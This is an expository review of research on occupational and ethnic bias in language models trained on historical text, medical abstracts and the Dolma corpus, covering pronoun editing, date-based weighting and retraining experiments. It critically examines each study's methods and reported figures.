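The most careful check of prejudice in a history model used a Polish model and looked at ethnic and religious groups instead of women. Kocur first prompted two versions of the model, Wieszcz-XIX, with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a stock newspaper topic of the period. The smaller version continued with a hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office. The larger one imitated a statistical report and invented the figures. It put the number of foreign Jews in a province at 700,000 and, three lines away, the total at 82,000. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger version wrote a birth notice.

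These are single samples, and the first prompt steers the model towards prejudice. Kocur therefore also examined 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The larger model named such a group in 320 of them, or 12.4 percent. Kocur read 32 of the 320 in random order and judged three to be prejudiced under a written definition.

Three in 32 is 9.4 percent, and 9.4 percent of 12.4 percent is about 1.2 percent of all neutral continuations. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3 percent. Even at 3 percent, someone could read thirty ordinary outputs and find one prejudiced passage or none, even though the model writes an antisemitic column when given the right headline.

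Five modern language models scored 301 continuations from an earlier version of the screen for prejudice, and the highest rate among the five sets of scores was 6.3 times the lowest. Kocur relied only on the hand reading.

The result applies better to open statements about women than to pronouns. A history model might seldom produce the claim that women lack the nerve for surgery under a neutral prompt, but produce it readily after a heading like "The question of lady doctors". Models use pronouns without being prompted to, so a bias in pronouns should show up under neutral prompts too. Kocur mentions that the Polish print of the period contains plenty of misogyny, but the screen didn't cover it.

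### Later text in an old corpus

Luo and colleagues investigated two anachronisms in the output of their model, TypewriterLM. Asked when Czechoslovakia was founded, it answered 1918, five years after its cut-off. An earlier version also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The probable sources were a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The catalog can date a volume by the year its series started, so later volumes passed the date filter. A medical journal founded in 1880 could bring in decades of later articles the same way.

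Talkie's builders trained a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of the model still correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The released model can also produce details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Later text can also enter a corpus through editors' additions. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model of classical Chinese on books composed before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu then redated the books and deleted passages containing names that showed they were written later. A search for other signs of later text found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor still in a medical classic.

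All these checks look for facts that can be dated. Attitudes are harder to detect, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because a sentence saying that women make good physicians contains no name or event that a filter could catch.

A small leak of later text shouldn't affect pronouns much, though. Kocur estimates that known later text makes up at most 0.38 percent of the Polish corpus. At the invented rates used earlier (95 percent "he" for doctors in old text, 55 percent in new), a leak of that size would lower the expected share of "he" by 0.15 percentage points, or by about 1.5 points after a modern-sounding prompt.

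Leakage of later text would usually make a history model look less stereotyped than its period, because later text links doctors with men less strongly. Leakage is therefore a weak objection when the model shows a stereotype, but a stronger one when it produces a surprisingly fair-minded remark.

Using modern models in post-training creates a bigger problem for the assistants. Claude Sonnet's ratings of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during training. A modern judge might also prefer answers that sound reasonable to people now, including answers about women. Levine and colleagues accept that this kind of training makes Talkie's behavior anachronistic, and report that an earlier version wrote in listicles afterward. They hope to eventually use history models as the judges. Until then, the base model is better evidence of what a model learns from the old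 text.

### Bad scans and missing voices

Software transcribes scanned pages of old print into training text, and it makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70 percent.

Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages from the Polish scans by hand. Eleven were in good shape, with errors in 0.68 percent of characters. The other nine could not be corrected, mostly because the software had run columns or neighboring articles together. Such merging can separate the word "doctor" from its pronoun in the next sentence and put another person's pronoun there. Single-letter errors could also skew pronoun counts, since a scan that loses the first letter of "she" leaves "he". Nobody seems to have measured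 how often either problem occurs.

Even perfect scans would cover only what libraries kept and digitized. TypewriterLM's text comes overwhelmingly from one American university, and four-fifths of the Polish corpus comes from one digital library in Kraków. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports a warning from a fellow researcher, Ahmad, that such models inherit the inequalities of their archives. Breen makes the same point about women, who were largely excluded from print in the nineteenth century and earlier. A history model can therefore reproduce how published authors wrote about nurses much better than how nurses talked about doctors.

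### The historians' case for leaving the text alone

The builders of these models mostly want to keep the prejudice in. Göttlich and colleagues compare a modern language model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who can't forget the war that followed. They want a model that reproduces the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgments of its period, and removing the offensive ones would defeat that purpose. The argument is strong for job stereotypes. If someone had deleted every remark against women doctors from a corpus of 1913, the output of a model trained on it would reflect the deletions as much as the attitudes of 1913.

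A historian who wants to know how often authors called the physician "he" can find out more directly by counting pronouns in the books than by using a model, and Breen insists that these models can't replace reading the sources. A model is more useful for finding out what training on those books does, including in sentences that no author wrote.

The risk depends on who uses the model. Kocur argues that suppressing the prejudice would reduce the model's value for research, but advises against offering it to the public as a chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation. *American Stories* (2023), which describes the newspaper collection behind Sarkar's models, says the collection retains outdated and offensive language because filtering would ruin it for studying how language changed. The paper also recommends against using the collection to train models that generate text, but approves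 of history-oriented models for research.

Luo and colleagues plan to add guardrails to future versions of TypewriterLM. Guardrails in the assistant would protect casual users but also alter the answers that historians want to study. Releasing an unaltered base model alongside the assistant, as the team has done so far, avoids most of this conflict.

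## Training on old medical abstracts, and correcting them first

Historians want a model to learn from old text as it was written, but developers of medical software may want the findings in old papers without the assumption that the physician is a man. In *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, Schaefer and Roberts (2025) took medical abstracts from 1965 to 1980, replaced the pronouns for people identified by their jobs with "they", and compared a model trained on the edited abstracts with one trained on the originals. This is the closest published experiment to the doctor and nurse example.

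### Finding the pronouns that belong to jobs

The abstracts came from PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's database of medical papers. Most gendered pronouns in it have nothing to do with jobs. Two people labeled 500 pronouns by hand and found that 323 referred to patients or trial participants, 115 to people with names, 24 to people identified by their job, and seven to animals. Software that changed every pronoun would mostly change those referring to patients, whose sex is medically relevant in a report on ovarian or prostate cancer.

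Schaefer and Roberts therefore asked Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, which noun each pronoun referred to, a task called pronoun resolution. They then asked it whether that noun referred to a patient, an occupation, a named person, an author of the abstract, an animal or something else. "Patient" took priority, so a surgeon undergoing an operation counted as a patient. A simple program then changed only the pronouns in the occupation group.

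A 1968 abstract mentions "the unwillingness of the surgeon to spend most of his time performing abortions". In the edited version, the surgeon spends "their time". In a 1977 abstract, "he or she", referring to any physician, became "they". "Dr. Mora and his staff", from a 1980 abstract, stayed the same because it names a real person.

Llama identified the right noun 98.8 percent of the time. In a separate check of 250 pronouns, the published accuracy figures imply that it linked 95 to occupations, 94 of them correctly, and missed three other occupational pronouns. Its mistakes tended to leave a job pronoun unedited, which is safer than changing a patient's pronoun. If one in 95 edits was wrong throughout the training text, about 15 abstracts would contain an incorrect edit.

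Out of 379,000 abstracts, the whole process changed 1,400, or about one in 270.

### Two models that differ in 1,400 abstracts

Both models started as copies of BERT-Base, a small model trained to predict hidden words in Wikipedia and books. Schaefer and Roberts continued training one copy on the original abstracts and called it 1965BERT. They trained the other on the same abstracts with the 1,400 edits and called it MOBERT, short for "Modern Occupational Bias Elimination with Refined Training". Training covered each set of abstracts three times.

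The test used 50 sentences from abstracts published after 1980, ten each about a physician, a surgeon, a doctor, a practitioner and a nurse. The models had to fill in a hidden pronoun in each sentence, choosing between the forms of "he", "she" and "they". In a 1981 sentence about the moral principles behind a doctor's work, BERT-Base and 1965BERT chose "his", and MOBERT chose "their". In a 2003 sentence about a physician carrying a mobile computer, BERT-Base and MOBERT chose "them", and 1965BERT chose "him".

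| Model | Training text | Share of "they" | Sentences out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Wikipedia and books | 40% | 20 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed abstracts | 20% | 10 |
| 1965BERT | BERT-Base's text, then the original 1965–1980 abstracts | 4% | 2 |
| MOBERT | BERT-Base's text, then the edited 1965–1980 abstracts | 70% | 35 |

The comparison between 1965BERT and MOBERT is the strongest part of the study. Both models had the same starting point and were trained on almost the same text, and a gap of 2 against 35 is far too large to come from the choice of sentences. This is good evidence that the edits caused the change, although the paper reports only one training run for each model.

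Editing just 0.4 percent of the abstracts had such a large effect because they contained nearly all the cases Llama found in which a gendered pronoun referred to a job. The other 99.6 percent contained little information about whether a physician is "he" or "they". A small amount of text can therefore determine which pronoun a model uses if it makes up most of the training text on that subject.

The drop from 40 percent in BERT-Base to 4 percent in 1965BERT is harder to interpret. Old abstracts may have made the model use "they" less, but recent abstracts might have done the same, since they are also formal medical prose. To find out, someone would have to train a third copy of BERT-Base on 379,000 abstracts from, say, 2005 to 2018. If its score also fell to around 4 percent, the style of medical abstracts would be a better explanation than their age.

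### PubMedBERT did not start from BERT-Base

PubMedBERT might look like a substitute for that missing model. Schaefer and Roberts write that it was built on BERT-Base, like 1965BERT and MOBERT, and trained on the complete PubMed dataset. If so, the fall from 40 to 20 percent would show how much training on PubMed as a whole reduces the use of "they".

*Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced PubMedBERT, describes the model differently. Gu and colleagues trained it from scratch, with a vocabulary taken from PubMed, to challenge the habit of starting from a general model such as BERT. PubMedBERT scored 81.2 on a collection of medical language tasks, slightly higher than the 80.3 scored by BioBERT, which did start from BERT. The training text was 14 million abstracts, about 3.2 billion words,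 rather than all of PubMed, since Gu and colleagues dropped every abstract shorter than 128 words.

PubMedBERT therefore didn't start with BERT-Base's preference for "they". Its 20 percent is a fair description of one medical model, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding PubMed to BERT-Base, and it can't be used to separate the effect of old abstracts from that of recent ones.

### "They" is not the opposite of a stereotype

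Every test sentence originally had a gendered pronoun, so a model that predicted all 50 pronouns correctly would have scored zero. By that standard, 1965BERT predicted medical writing better than MOBERT did. MOBERT's 70 percent shows how far the edits moved it from the original wording, as intended, but it does not measure whether the model links doctors with men and nurses with women.

A model could score well and still link jobs to gender. Suppose that before editing, a model gives "he" a probability of 90 percent for a doctor, "she" 6 percent and "they" 4 percent. Afterward it gives "he" 28 percent, "she" 2 percent and "they" 70 percent. The score for "they" has risen sharply, but "he" is still 14 times as likely as "she", compared with 15 times before. These numbers are invented, because the paper doesn't report how often each model chose "he" or "she". A model that used "she" for every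 doctor and "he" for every nurse would have scored the same as one that did the reverse.

MOBERT's results for each job show another problem:

| Job | Mentions in the edited abstracts | "They" in ten test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 298 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 135 | 10 |
| Doctor | 89 | 7 |
| Practitioner | 68 | 6 |
| Nurse | 64 | 3 |

Schaefer and Roberts suggest that the model did better on jobs it had seen more often in edited form. That fits the order of the table, but "practitioner" and "nurse" appeared almost equally often, and "practitioner" scored twice as high. With ten sentences per job, a difference of three could be luck. BERT-Base may also have linked nurses with "she" so firmly that 64 examples were too few to change it. The paper gives no scores by job for the other models, so we can't tell whether 30 percent for nurses was an improvement.

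If the pattern is real, the edited model uses "they" for every physician but still uses a gendered pronoun for most nurses. A reader of its output might no longer assume that the physician is a man, but still assume that the nurse is a woman.

The paper also contains two discrepancies. The five job scores add up to 36 out of 50 sentences, or 72 percent, but the reported total is 70 percent. The test sentences also supposedly came from the annotated set of 500, which contained only 24 job pronouns, too few for 50 sentences about jobs. The smaller set of 250 contained 97, so the two sets may have been mixed up. Neither discrepancy could explain the 66-point gap between the models, but anyone repeating the test would need the original list of sentences.

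### TeDi-BERT and the women missing from trials

Changing pronouns can't correct what the old papers report. For decades, clinical trials left women out, so doctors knew less about how drugs affected them. In 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trials to include women, and the share of women in trials has since grown in many areas of medicine. Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) tried to use that trend in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*. Their model, TeDi-BERT, deals with patients rather than job stereotypes, but its method could apply to any bias that weakens over time.

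The abstracts in this study are much newer than those used for 1965BERT. Agmon and colleagues labeled trial abstracts from 2010–2013 as old and those from 2016–2018 as new, and left out the years between to make the two groups easier to tell apart. They then trained two programs against each other. A small BERT model turned each abstract into numbers, and a classifier used the numbers to guess whether the abstract was old or new. Whenever the classifier guessed correctly, training adjusted the BERT model to make the guess harder, so old and new abstracts should gradually come to look alike to the classifier.

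A model could defeat the classifier by giving every abstract the same numbers, which would make it useless. To prevent this, Agmon and colleagues also penalized the model for moving too far from a frozen copy of a medical BERT, called the anchor. The model's total penalty was

0.4 × word-prediction error − 0.3 × classifier's error + 0.3 × distance from the anchor.

The minus sign means that the model does better when the classifier does worse. As the paper describes it, this formula only makes the two groups hard to distinguish, which could happen if the old abstracts moved toward the new ones or if the new ones moved toward the old. A further test suggests that the movement was mostly from old toward new, as intended. TeDi-BERT's results for which medical terms are related were closer to those of a model trained on 2020 abstracts than the ordinary medical BERT's were.

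Agmon and colleagues tested the model on one large hospital's records. The model predicted which patients would have an unplanned return to intensive care or die within 30 days, and how many days each patient would stay. They compared it with an ordinary BERT trained on the same trial abstracts.

| Task | Patients | Ordinary medical BERT | TeDi-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to intensive care (higher is better) | Women | 0.62 | 0.64 |
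| | Men | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Average error in length of stay, in days (lower is better) | Women | 4.62 | 4.56 |
| | Men | 4.60 | 4.54 |

The score for the first task is the chance that the model ranks a patient who did return or die above one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All four improvements were statistically significant but small. Predictions of length of stay improved by about an hour and a half.

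Agmon and colleagues write that TeDi-BERT narrowed the gap between the sexes, but in their rounded figures, predictions in both tasks were 0.02 worse for women than for men both before and after the change. The equal gains for men suggest that the model learned about general progress in medicine as well as women's enrollment. The paper does report a larger benefit for women from ethnic minorities, which fits the theory better.

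For comparison, the study also tested a method that removes gender from a model's numbers. A simple program could tell words associated with women from words associated with men 93 percent of the time before the method was applied, and only 37 percent of the time afterward. The treated model did worse than the untreated one at both hospital tasks, and in predicting length of stay it did worse than even a BERT with no medical training. Agmon and colleagues conclude that a patient's sex is valuable clinical information, which supports Schaefer and Roberts's decision to leave patients' pronouns unchanged.

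Recent trials are also an imperfect standard for correcting older ones, because a model trained on their abstracts can't learn results that the abstracts leave out. *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials* found that 46.4 percent of 632 sampled heart studies mentioned sex or gender in the abstract, and 39.9 percent took it into account when analyzing the main outcomes. Of the studies that reported harmful side effects, 2.6 percent reported them separately by sex.

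### What editing can damage

Even a careful edit of job pronouns can remove important information. Schaefer and Roberts give the example of an abstract about "the relationship between a female surgeon and her partner". Changing "her" to "their" would weaken a sentence about the difficulties female surgeons face. Schaefer and Roberts's rule depends on whether the pronoun refers to a job, and here it does. An editor could add an exception for marked terms such as "female surgeon", but this could miss an abstract that mentions its surgeons are women three sentences before the pronoun.

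The researchers found no case in their tests where an edit removed important medical information. But they didn't test MOBERT on a medical task, so they don't know whether the edits made it worse at medicine. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021) studied removing gendered language from clinical text, where the risk of losing medical information is greater because so many of the pronouns describe patients.

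Other researchers swap genders instead of removing them. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of "the guy programmed at his computer". The researchers add a copy about a woman at "her" computer and give the model both versions, so the text stays natural but no longer links the job to one gender. In medical text, though, careless swapping would introduce errors, such as men with ovarian cancer.

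Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, measured how much gender swapping harms performance in small models trained on 100 million words. They added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59 percent larger. The model learned some grammar more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and it was clearly less biased by the end. When they instead duplicated the same number of random sentences, performance dropped about as much, but bias fell only slightly. Most of the loss in performance therefore came from the added length, while the balance between genders accounted for most of the reduction in bias.

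They also used a language model to randomly swap references to gender and race throughout the corpus, which reduced bias more and slightly improved performance. But when the team had Llama 3.3 rewrite toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little, and they suspect that Llama's own biases entered the corpus along with its style. Schaefer and Roberts mostly avoided this risk by using Llama only to classify pronouns and taking the replacements from a fixed list.

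*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) also says that ordinary swapping often weakens a model's language ability. It proposes having a large model write more context around the swapped sentences so that they look more like the original training text. That may make a general model more fluent, but in a medical corpus the added context would be invented.

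### Using the date instead of changing the words

Developers can also leave every sentence intact and use its date to decide how the model learns from it.

The mildest method is to give old text less weight by drawing it less often during training. This has little effect if the corpus contains little old text. In the invented example used earlier, halving the weight of old text lowers the share of "he" after "the doctor" from 57 to 56 percent if 5 percent of the corpus is old, and from about 73 to 66 percent if 44 percent is old.

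Giving more weight to recent text can help in ways unrelated to gender. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* compared models trained on all web text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the following year's web text and PubMed abstracts, but showed no clear advantage on scientific papers from a preprint archive. When the researchers gave the models a little extra training on PubMed abstracts, abstracts from the most recent year always worked best. They recommend using older text less often without discarding it. Agmon and colleagues also found that giving more weight to the older trial abstracts made both hospital predictions worse.

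Developers can keep the old text and put a date label, such as "1968" or "2015," before each abstract during training. A user can later ask for text from either year. In the same invented example, a model that learned the labels perfectly would use "he" for 95 percent of doctors after an old date and 55 percent after a recent one. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) showed that adding dates to news text helped a model memorize facts that change over time. The paper didn't study job stereotypes, which also change over time.

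Labels have two drawbacks. Adding them requires knowing each document's date, which is easy for PubMed but often impossible for web pages. Users also rarely date their questions, so the model must work without labels too. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) addresses the second problem for labels that give a document's web address by using them for the first 90 percent of training and leaving them out for the last 10 percent. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. They may have the same trouble with a short, unlabeled question about a doctor.

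Developers can also train a separate model for each period. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six models, each on two years of web text from between 2013 and 2024, and combined their predictions. For a question about 2016, the system ignores every model trained on later text. This reduced errors from using information from after the date in question by up to 15 percent, but average accuracy on general tasks was 49.6 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for one model trained on all the periods. The system blocks only models trained on later text, while someone worried about old stereotypes would want to block the earlier ones. Faro and colleagues also had to sort pages by crawl date, so even the newest model could have been trained on old text.

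Removing old text is the simplest method, and in medicine it would discard only a small share of the data. The 379,000 abstracts from 1965 to 1980 are about 1.3 percent of the 29 million that Schaefer and Roberts started with, and PubMed gains more than a million a year. But an old abstract may be one of very few reports on a rare disease or a drug that doctors no longer use. Removing old abstracts also wouldn't eliminate gendered pronouns, because all 50 of the test sentences containing them came from after 1980.

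Removing text by content can be more precise than removing it by date. When Trhlik and colleagues deleted the 3.4 percent of sentences that software had flagged as toxic or hateful, bias fell significantly and performance fell slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less. But like the filter for Common Corpus, this method would keep a polite sentence about the physician and "his" patients.

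### How far the tests on larger models go

BERT-Base is small, with about 100 million parameters, and so are the models Trhlik and colleagues used. They chose small models because a training run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT. They found that small models responded to bias-reduction methods much as BERT did, but they warn that promising methods still need testing on larger models, especially those that write text word by word.

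Researchers have tried parts of each approach on such models:

| Approach | Test on a larger model | Parameters | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Further training of Llama 3.1 on gender-edited text | 8 billion | Whether editing works from the start of training |
| Weighting by date | Further training of Llama 3.1 on recent cybersecurity examples | 8 billion | Any effect on gender |
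| Labeling | Labels for type, language, domain and source | 11 billion in use at a time | Labels for dates |
| Removing by date | Training only on text up to a chosen date | 4 billion | The effect of removing old text instead of new |

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports uneven results from the editing test. Before the extra training, Llama continued sentences about stereotypically male jobs with men and those about stereotypically female jobs with women. Afterward, its bias score for male jobs was close to zero (0.03), but it slightly overcorrected for female jobs (0.24). MOBERT also responded differently to the two kinds of job, so a single average for all jobs can hide a problem with one kind.

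In the cybersecurity test in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, choosing examples from the most recent year instead of all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's material by an average of 2.6 points. The labels come from *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a large model whose developers put a short description before each training document. They could have added the year wherever they knew it, but they don't list it among their labels.

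In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) removed text written after a cut-off date so that a model used to test financial predictions had no information about later events. They found that larger models trained this way performed much closer to models trained without a cut-off. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6 billion parameters on web text in date order to study how models learn facts that change. Sorting and filtering text by date is therefore practical for models of this size. But nobody appears to have used either method to reduce the influence of old text in a model with billions of parameters and then checked which pronouns the model gives to doctors and nurses.

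## Tracing a modern model's stereotypes back to its training text

To find out where a model learned to write "he" for doctors, researchers need the text it trained on, which most developers keep private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text for its OLMo models, the order in which the models received it, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Outsiders can therefore compare the text with what the models write, and can change the text and repeat part of the training.

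### Counting jobs in Dolma and in OLMo's output

Thaler and colleagues made the comparison for OLMo 7B, a model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of the Dolma corpus. They listed 220 jobs and sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each. In sentences that mentioned the job, software counted male words such as "he" and "husband" and the matching female words.

For the model's side of the comparison, the researchers wrote 23 openings. Thirteen were neutral (such as "On a typical day, the nurse"), five were flattering and five were unflattering. They generated 50 continuations for every job and opening under each of four word-sampling settings. This produced about a million texts from the base model, and just over three million in total, including those from the two post-trained versions they also tested. They kept a text only if all its gendered words were male or all were female.

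In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" was the most female, at 84.8 percent. The base model's output followed the corpus closely. For every opening and setting, the more female words a job had in Dolma, the more often the model made the worker a woman. The type of opening and the setting explained less than 3 percent of the variation in how often women appeared, so calling the worker diligent or negligent made little difference.

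The study's main score measures how far a job's gendered words are from an even split between male and female. If 75 percent are male, the score is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. An even split scores 0, and a job that appears with only one gender scores 0.5.

| Jobs | Score in Dolma | Score in the base model's output | Change in women's share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | −12.6 |
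| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | −2.2 |
| Personal care and service | 0.08 | 0.02 | −5.6 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | −7.3 |

On average, the model's output was more lopsided than its training text. Judging by the scores, women's share of healthcare practitioners fell from about 41 percent in Dolma to about 30 percent in the output, one of the larger drops in the study.

### What the score hides

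The score doesn't show which gender is ahead. In personal care, the score fell from 0.08 to 0.02 and women's share also fell, so that share must have gone from about 58 percent to about 52. The model came closer to an even split by writing about fewer women, as it did for most kinds of work.

A second problem with the scores for groups of jobs is that a job that leans female can cancel one that leans male. This matters more for doctors and nurses. "Homemaker", one of four jobs in the cleaning group, is 84.8 percent female, which is 0.348 from an even split. Even if the other three jobs were evenly split, the average distance for the group would be about 0.09, yet the published score for cleaning in Dolma is 0.02. The calculation must therefore combine the jobs before measuring the distance.

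The low score for healthcare practitioners in Dolma could reflect mild stereotypes or strong ones that partly cancel. If "nurse" were 80 percent female and "surgeon" 80 percent male, a group containing just those two would score zero. The real group has 20 job titles, including "nurse" and many kinds of doctor, which make up most of the list. The published scores don't list doctors and nurses separately.

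The counts also share two problems with the schoolbook counts. A gendered word in a sentence about a doctor may refer to the patient, and male words may be more common throughout the corpus, regardless of the job.

Some of the apparent amplification may come from how the researchers counted. In Dolma they counted words, but in the output they counted whole texts and threw out the mixed ones. Suppose each text is about two people, a doctor and a visitor, and each is independently a man 60 percent of the time. Both are men in 36 percent of the texts and both are women in 16 percent. Of the texts left after removing the mixed ones, 69 percent are male, although only 60 percent of the people are men. The real effect is probably smaller, because many texts mention only one person, but researchers should rule it out before attributing the whole 8.5 points to the model.

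### What a correlation can establish here

The base model's stereotypes must come from its training text in some way, but it is harder to tell which part of the text they come from. A model could learn to expect a male surgeon from sentences that pair "surgeon" with "he", or from mentions of men's names, wives or other male-dominated jobs near the word "surgeon". Jobs that often appear with "he" tend to appear with these too, so the correlation would look the same whichever one the model learned from.

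A training corpus and the model trained on it can both be skewed without matching word for word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation systems that have to choose a grammatical gender for words that describe people. The researchers counted how often each term was masculine or feminine in the training text, which leaned masculine overall. A system that simply copied the text would have given each term its more common gender, but none of the systems followed the text closely term by term. The study concludes that the systems' bias can't be reduced to imbalances in the training data. This doesn't contradict the OLMo correlation, because these systems also receive a speaker's voice, which OLMo does not.

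### Rewinding OLMo 2

A stronger test is to change the suspected sentences, repeat the training and see whether the model changes. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did this in *Rewriting History* (2025) with two versions of OLMo 2, which have about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Retraining a whole model is expensive, so they started from an early checkpoint and repeated only 500 training steps for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B model.

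The researchers tested the models on pronoun resolution, using 783 pairs of sentences from WinoBias, a standard test. One pair consists of "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he" instead of "she". A biased model picks the right person more often when the pronoun fits the job's stereotype, and they measured bias as that difference in accuracy.

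The researchers selected the pairs where a model was right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other one. They then searched the text the model would train on next for documents that mentioned the jobs in those pairs. In documents about stereotypically male jobs, they changed every male pronoun to a female one, and in a separate experiment they did the reverse for stereotypically female jobs. They used a program that analyzes grammar to help with pronouns that have more than one possible replacement, since "his book" becomes "her book" but "the book was his" becomes "the book was hers". Finally, they retrained the model from the checkpoint on the altered text, in the original order.

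| Model | Stereotype of the jobs | Sentence pairs tested | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1B | Female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B | Male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B | Female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The swap reduced the accuracy gap in all four cases. The 1B model was more biased before the swap, and its gap shrank more. Nadkarni and colleagues show the reductions in a chart but don't give percentages. An exact figure for the 7B model would mean little, because with 18 pairs a single changed answer moves accuracy by almost six points.

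The researchers' choice of pairs could have produced a false result. They selected pairs that the original model had failed in a biased way, so the gap on those pairs started at 100 points by design. Repeating the training on the same text gives a slightly different model each time, because of small variations when many processors share the work. Some of the failed pairs would therefore come out right by chance, and the gap would shrink even if the text were unchanged. To account for this, the researchers also retrained on the unaltered text and ran each version three times. They measured the effect of the swap as the difference between the altered and unaltered runs.

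This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the two sets of runs started from the same point and used the same documents in the same order, with only the pronouns changed. So pronouns in documents that mention a job help cause the model's bias about that job, at least early in training.

### Why the gap shrank but did not close

The gap more likely remains because most of the relevant text was left unchanged than because part of the stereotype comes from something other than the text.

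The 1B model trained on ordinary text for 5,500 steps before the 500 steps on altered text, so about 92 percent of its training text was unchanged. For the 7B model, the figure was 93 percent. Even the altered documents kept their other signs of gender, because the researchers changed only pronouns. An altered sentence could read "Mr. Harris, the surgeon, washed her hands," where "Mr." still indicates a man.

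The swap was also imprecise because it changed every pronoun of the chosen gender in a document, including those that didn't refer to the person with the job. In an article about a male surgeon and a male patient, both would become "she", and the edits to the patient's pronouns would teach the model nothing about surgeons.

In a companion experiment in the same paper, Nadkarni and colleagues tested how replacing more documents affects a model's learning of facts such as the capital of France. In one stretch of training, they replaced the documents that contained both "Paris" and "France", and did the same for other facts the model was about to learn. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above a simple guessing rule. When they replaced every document that mentioned either term, learning stopped completely. This broader edit replaced between 17 and 44 percent of the documents,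 compared with less than 5 percent for the narrower one.

The factual knowledge that survived the narrow edit therefore came from other documents in the same stretch. The same could be true of job stereotypes, but nobody checked by removing every document that mentioned a surgeon. Removing that much text would also change the model in other ways.

### The Pythia experiment and the weight of recent text

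Nadkarni and colleagues based their swap on an experiment by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers also published the order of the training data. The researchers repeated the last 7 percent of training for four models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with every male pronoun changed to a female one, whatever the document was about. For one of the models, they also repeated the last 21 percent this way.

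Every model gave fewer stereotyped answers on WinoBias, and the largest went past neutral and favored answers that contradict the stereotypes. General language ability declined very little.

The result is harder to interpret than the OLMo 2 result because the two groups used the test differently. The Pythia version measured which pronoun the model gave a higher probability. Suppose a model gives "he" nine times the probability of "she" for a mechanic, and one-ninth for a nurse. If retraining makes "she" 20 times as likely relative to "he" for every job, "she" becomes the more likely pronoun for both. The model's answer for the mechanic no longer fits the stereotype, but the odds of "he" are still 81 times as high for the mechanic as for the nurse. Retraining on text full of "she" could therefore lower the score without weakening the link between jobs and gender. Nadkarni and colleagues supplied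 the pronoun and had the model predict the job, so a general preference for "she" would have had much less effect.

Either way, the size of the Pythia effect suggests that text from late in training has a disproportionate influence. If a corpus used "he" for 80 percent of mechanics, changing the last 7 percent of training would lower the overall figure only to about 74 percent. A model that weighted all its training text equally would still be clearly more likely to use "he".

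The influence of old books therefore probably depends on when they appear in training as well as on how many there are. The Common Pile left its old-book collections out of the last phase of training, so those books may have influenced the finished models even less than their 2.1 percent share suggests.

### Nobody sorted the documents by date

Thaler and colleagues describe the imbalance in Dolma as reflecting historical occupational stereotypes, but they count a 2018 web page that calls a surgeon "he" the same as a 1918 manual that does. Nadkarni and colleagues and the Pythia team also ignored the date of the text when they changed its pronouns. Their experiments show that the training text causes at least part of the bias, but the results would have been the same if all the responsible text were from the past ten years.

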